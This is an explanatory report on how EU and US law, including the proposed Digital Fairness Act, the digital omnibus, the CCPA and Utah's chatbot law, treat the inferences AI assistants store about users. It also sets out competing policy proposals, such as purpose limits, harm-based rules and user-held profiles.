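On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would close part of that gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend an existing ban to traders outside online platforms. The ban covers profiling-based ads that use sensitive data or reach people known to be minors. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to harm someone the trader knows to be a minor or vulnerable. Another article would ban all traders from using manipulative interfaces. In some cross-border cases the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

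The Commission's earlier plans went further on vulnerability. The examples of unfair targeting in its July 2025 public consultation included ads that exploited "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment still included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposed Article 12 leaves it out. An advertiser could apparently still use "User has a fear of failure" to sell coaching to Marta, unless the note counted as health data or the ad broke the rules on manipulation.

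BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, gave a good reason for a wider rule when it reported that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". The first clearly suggests a health condition. The second might not be sensitive data under the GDPR, but it would be just as useful to a dishonest seller. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from a privacy think tank, replied that new rules on vulnerability would be redundant and would harm privacy. The privacy concern is real, because a company cannot reliably avoid exploiting lonely people unless it knows who is lonely. The Commission's draft deals with this by stating that traders need not collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it could also reward companies for not checking whether their customers are vulnerable.

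*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomed the new prohibitions but objected that the proposal still left too much of the work to users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) called for further study of whether the proposal would protect people adequately when AI agents act for them or companies personalise prices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act came into force.

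The other proposal, the digital omnibus, would loosen some existing rules. The Commission presented it in November 2025 as a way to cut companies' compliance costs, with amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). For profiles, one of the most important questions was whether the EU would narrow the definition of personal data, which could have put some embeddings outside the GDPR. The Council agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the current definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the Parliament come next, so this is not yet settled. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised the Council's position for opening personal data to AI training and weakening data protection.

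The Commission's original draft would also let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Companies do receive requests meant only to burden them, but people also use access to gather evidence. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* series, concluded that the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work. The 80 people who gave Dash and colleagues their ChatGPT records had requested them for research, and under the draft a company might have argued that research was not a valid purpose.

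### California and other American states

The United States mostly regulates particular kinds of data and unfair business practices, so Marta's rights would vary by state. California's are among the strongest. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile, including inferences about psychological trends, predispositions and attitudes. The note "User has a fear of failure" fits this description closely. Loomba and Leong note that a system's conclusions about someone can be as regulated as what the person said. A Californian can request a copy of the note and a correction. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose inferences they generated internally.

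California also has new rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, meaning those about finance or lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. They must tell people before using it, explain on request how it worked in their case and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules explicitly exclude advertising, and they clearly don't cover an assistant's choice of recipe or restaurant.

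The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The rules would not apply if a manager at a Californian company understood the leadership score, considered other information and had the power to overrule the score. In a similar case, the *SCHUFA* ruling could apply to the company that produced the score if the manager drew strongly on it. California's definition is easier for a business to apply, but the outcome depends heavily on whether the manager really reviews the file or just approves what the software recommends.

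California's other 2026 change concerns companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January, their operators have had to make clear that users are talking to software when a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a procedure for users who mention suicide. These safety duties do little to regulate the profile. A Utah law that took effect in May 2025 regulates the data more directly, generally prohibiting companies that offer mental-health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, or using it to choose or customise ads. If Marta had discussed her fear of failure with such a chatbot in Utah, the company could not have used the conversation to sell her coaching. If she had used a general assistant instead, the law would have applied only if the assistant met the law's definition of a mental-health chatbot.

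Federal regulators have also begun to examine chatbot data. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots, such as how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. Such orders gather evidence and do not accuse a company of breaking the law.

### Limit the purpose or punish the harm

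The CDT researchers Sampson and Bogen would limit how a company can use information according to why the user disclosed it. Their best argument is that if protection depends on settings, people have to make informed choices across dozens or hundreds of services, and few have the time. A setting also works only if the software follows it, and notes in ordinary language are difficult to sort by purpose. Marta might write, "My back hurts and I can't face that interview," which is partly about health and partly about work.

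The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation already requires companies to collect data only for specified purposes and not to process them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. But if the stated purpose is "to personalise your experience", nearly anything the assistant does with the note will fit. The CDT proposal would make a difference only if regulators required narrower purposes, such as help with one job application.

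The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite approach in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. It wants governments to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself". In its view, autonomy includes being able to cope with too many choices, and an assistant that remembers can give people more control over their lives. It notes that fraud detection and accessibility tools also rely on inference. Strict purpose limits could make the assistant less helpful to Marta, who mentioned her night shifts when planning meals but would probably be glad if it also considered them when booking a hotel.

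ITIF is also right that some past warnings proved exaggerated. Activists once called radio tags in shops "spy chips" and predicted mass surveillance of shoppers, but the tags mostly ended up in stock control, hotel keys and toll payments. ITIF cites research linking the GDPR to lower investment in European start-ups, and argues that heavy compliance costs favour large companies. It adds that restricting all inference because any two facts might reveal a third would treat trivial and serious risks alike.

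This approach fails when nobody notices the harm. A person who cannot get a phone contract knows that something happened, but someone who never hears about a better-paid job has nothing to report. In the PRISK tests, people rated answers almost equally useful even when a profile had made them less balanced. ITIF also infers people's preferences from their continued use of personalised services. Continued use shows that they value the service, but it is weaker evidence that they accept every inference, especially those they never saw.

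The two sides agree on several points. ITIF supports transparency, deletion, opt-outs and data portability, and both sides doubt that constant consent requests help. They disagree mainly about whether a company should face limits before anyone has shown harm. A rule could set limits by type of information, letting Marta's shift pattern move freely between tasks but confining notes about her health or state of mind to the task that produced them. The company would then have to classify its notes correctly, and its software might file "User has a fear of failure" under career advice rather than state of mind.

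### A profile the user carries

In March 2026 a workshop organised by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Amazon Web Services and the Gates and Mozilla foundations proposed that users hold their own profiles. Its report, *The Future of Personal AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), describes a user-owned memory that works with any assistant. Each entry would have a source, a date and a confidence rating. When an assistant needed information, a separate program would check what the user had allowed and release only what the task required. A log would show which assistants had read or changed which entries.

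The strongest case for this design is that a company has little reason to help people leave with a detailed profile. The GDPR's right to portability does not solve this, because it covers data that people provided, including records of their activity, but not what the company inferred. Marta could take her messages to a competitor but not the note about her fear, though she might be glad to lose it. The workshop's design would mark the note as an inference and keep it visible, so that she could correct or remove it before another assistant used it.

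Similar projects have struggled. Solid, a system for storing personal data in "pods" that their owners control, took effort to use, and few services were compatible with it. The workshop participants expect language models to make the idea more practical, since people can describe what they want to share in ordinary words. But a company that receives an entry could copy it, and withdrawing permission later would not erase the copy. A single store of data about someone's work, health and finances would also be valuable to a thief. Stanford HAI acknowledges that mistakes could spread between services, which would be worse than a mistake confined to one assistant.

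An entry can be wrong even when a label shows where it came from. The report illustrates its design with a boy's vaccination record, marked "confirmed" and last updated on 2 February 2026, which lists a flu vaccination dated 12 October 2026, eight months after the update. A person might spot the mistake, but an assistant that relied on the "confirmed" label could tell the family that he didn't need a vaccination that autumn.

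The participants also suggested giving conversations with AI legal protection similar to that for conversations with a lawyer. One reason to consider this is the Future of Privacy Forum's warning that people who confide in chatbots may become targets for law enforcement as well as criminals. A lawyer, however, has professional duties to the client and can lose the right to practise. Legal privilege for chats would protect the note about Marta's fear from outsiders, but the company could still use it unless the law also imposed duties of loyalty on the company.

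### What companies still do not have to test or disclose

Neither the GDPR nor California's rules require an assistant's developer to measure and publish how often its profiles are wrong. The GDPR obliges companies to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, but a company can offer a correction page without knowing its error rate. The Stanford workshop proposed measuring how memories drift, contradict each other and accumulate errors, and how easily users can repair them. A basic, inexpensive test would be to ask users about 1,000 random inferences. If they rejected 150, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about 2 percentage points. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the profiles were getting worse. Users can misjudge themselves, so some rejected inferences might be right, but a sharp rise in rejections would be worth investigating.

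Companies also have no general duty to tell people when a profile has changed an answer. OpenAI voluntarily discloses some of this in ChatGPT's Sources display, which may be incomplete. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that set a price using a customer's personal data, with some exceptions, to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A similar label on every personalised answer would soon become meaningless because it would appear almost everywhere. It would be more useful to tell people when a specific profile entry removed options or changed a recommendation, as in "I left out senior posts because I assumed you were worried about failing." To do this reliably, the company would need to know what the answer would have been without that entry, which means paying to generate a second answer.

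Independent researchers have the least secure position. The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, a route that opened fully in October 2025, but it doesn't cover assistants outside those categories. Researchers can also rely on volunteers who request their own records, as long as the omnibus does not restrict such requests, but volunteers can share only what the company gives them. No current rule gives researchers a general right to test, inside a company's system, how often a note like Marta's changes the jobs an assistant suggests.
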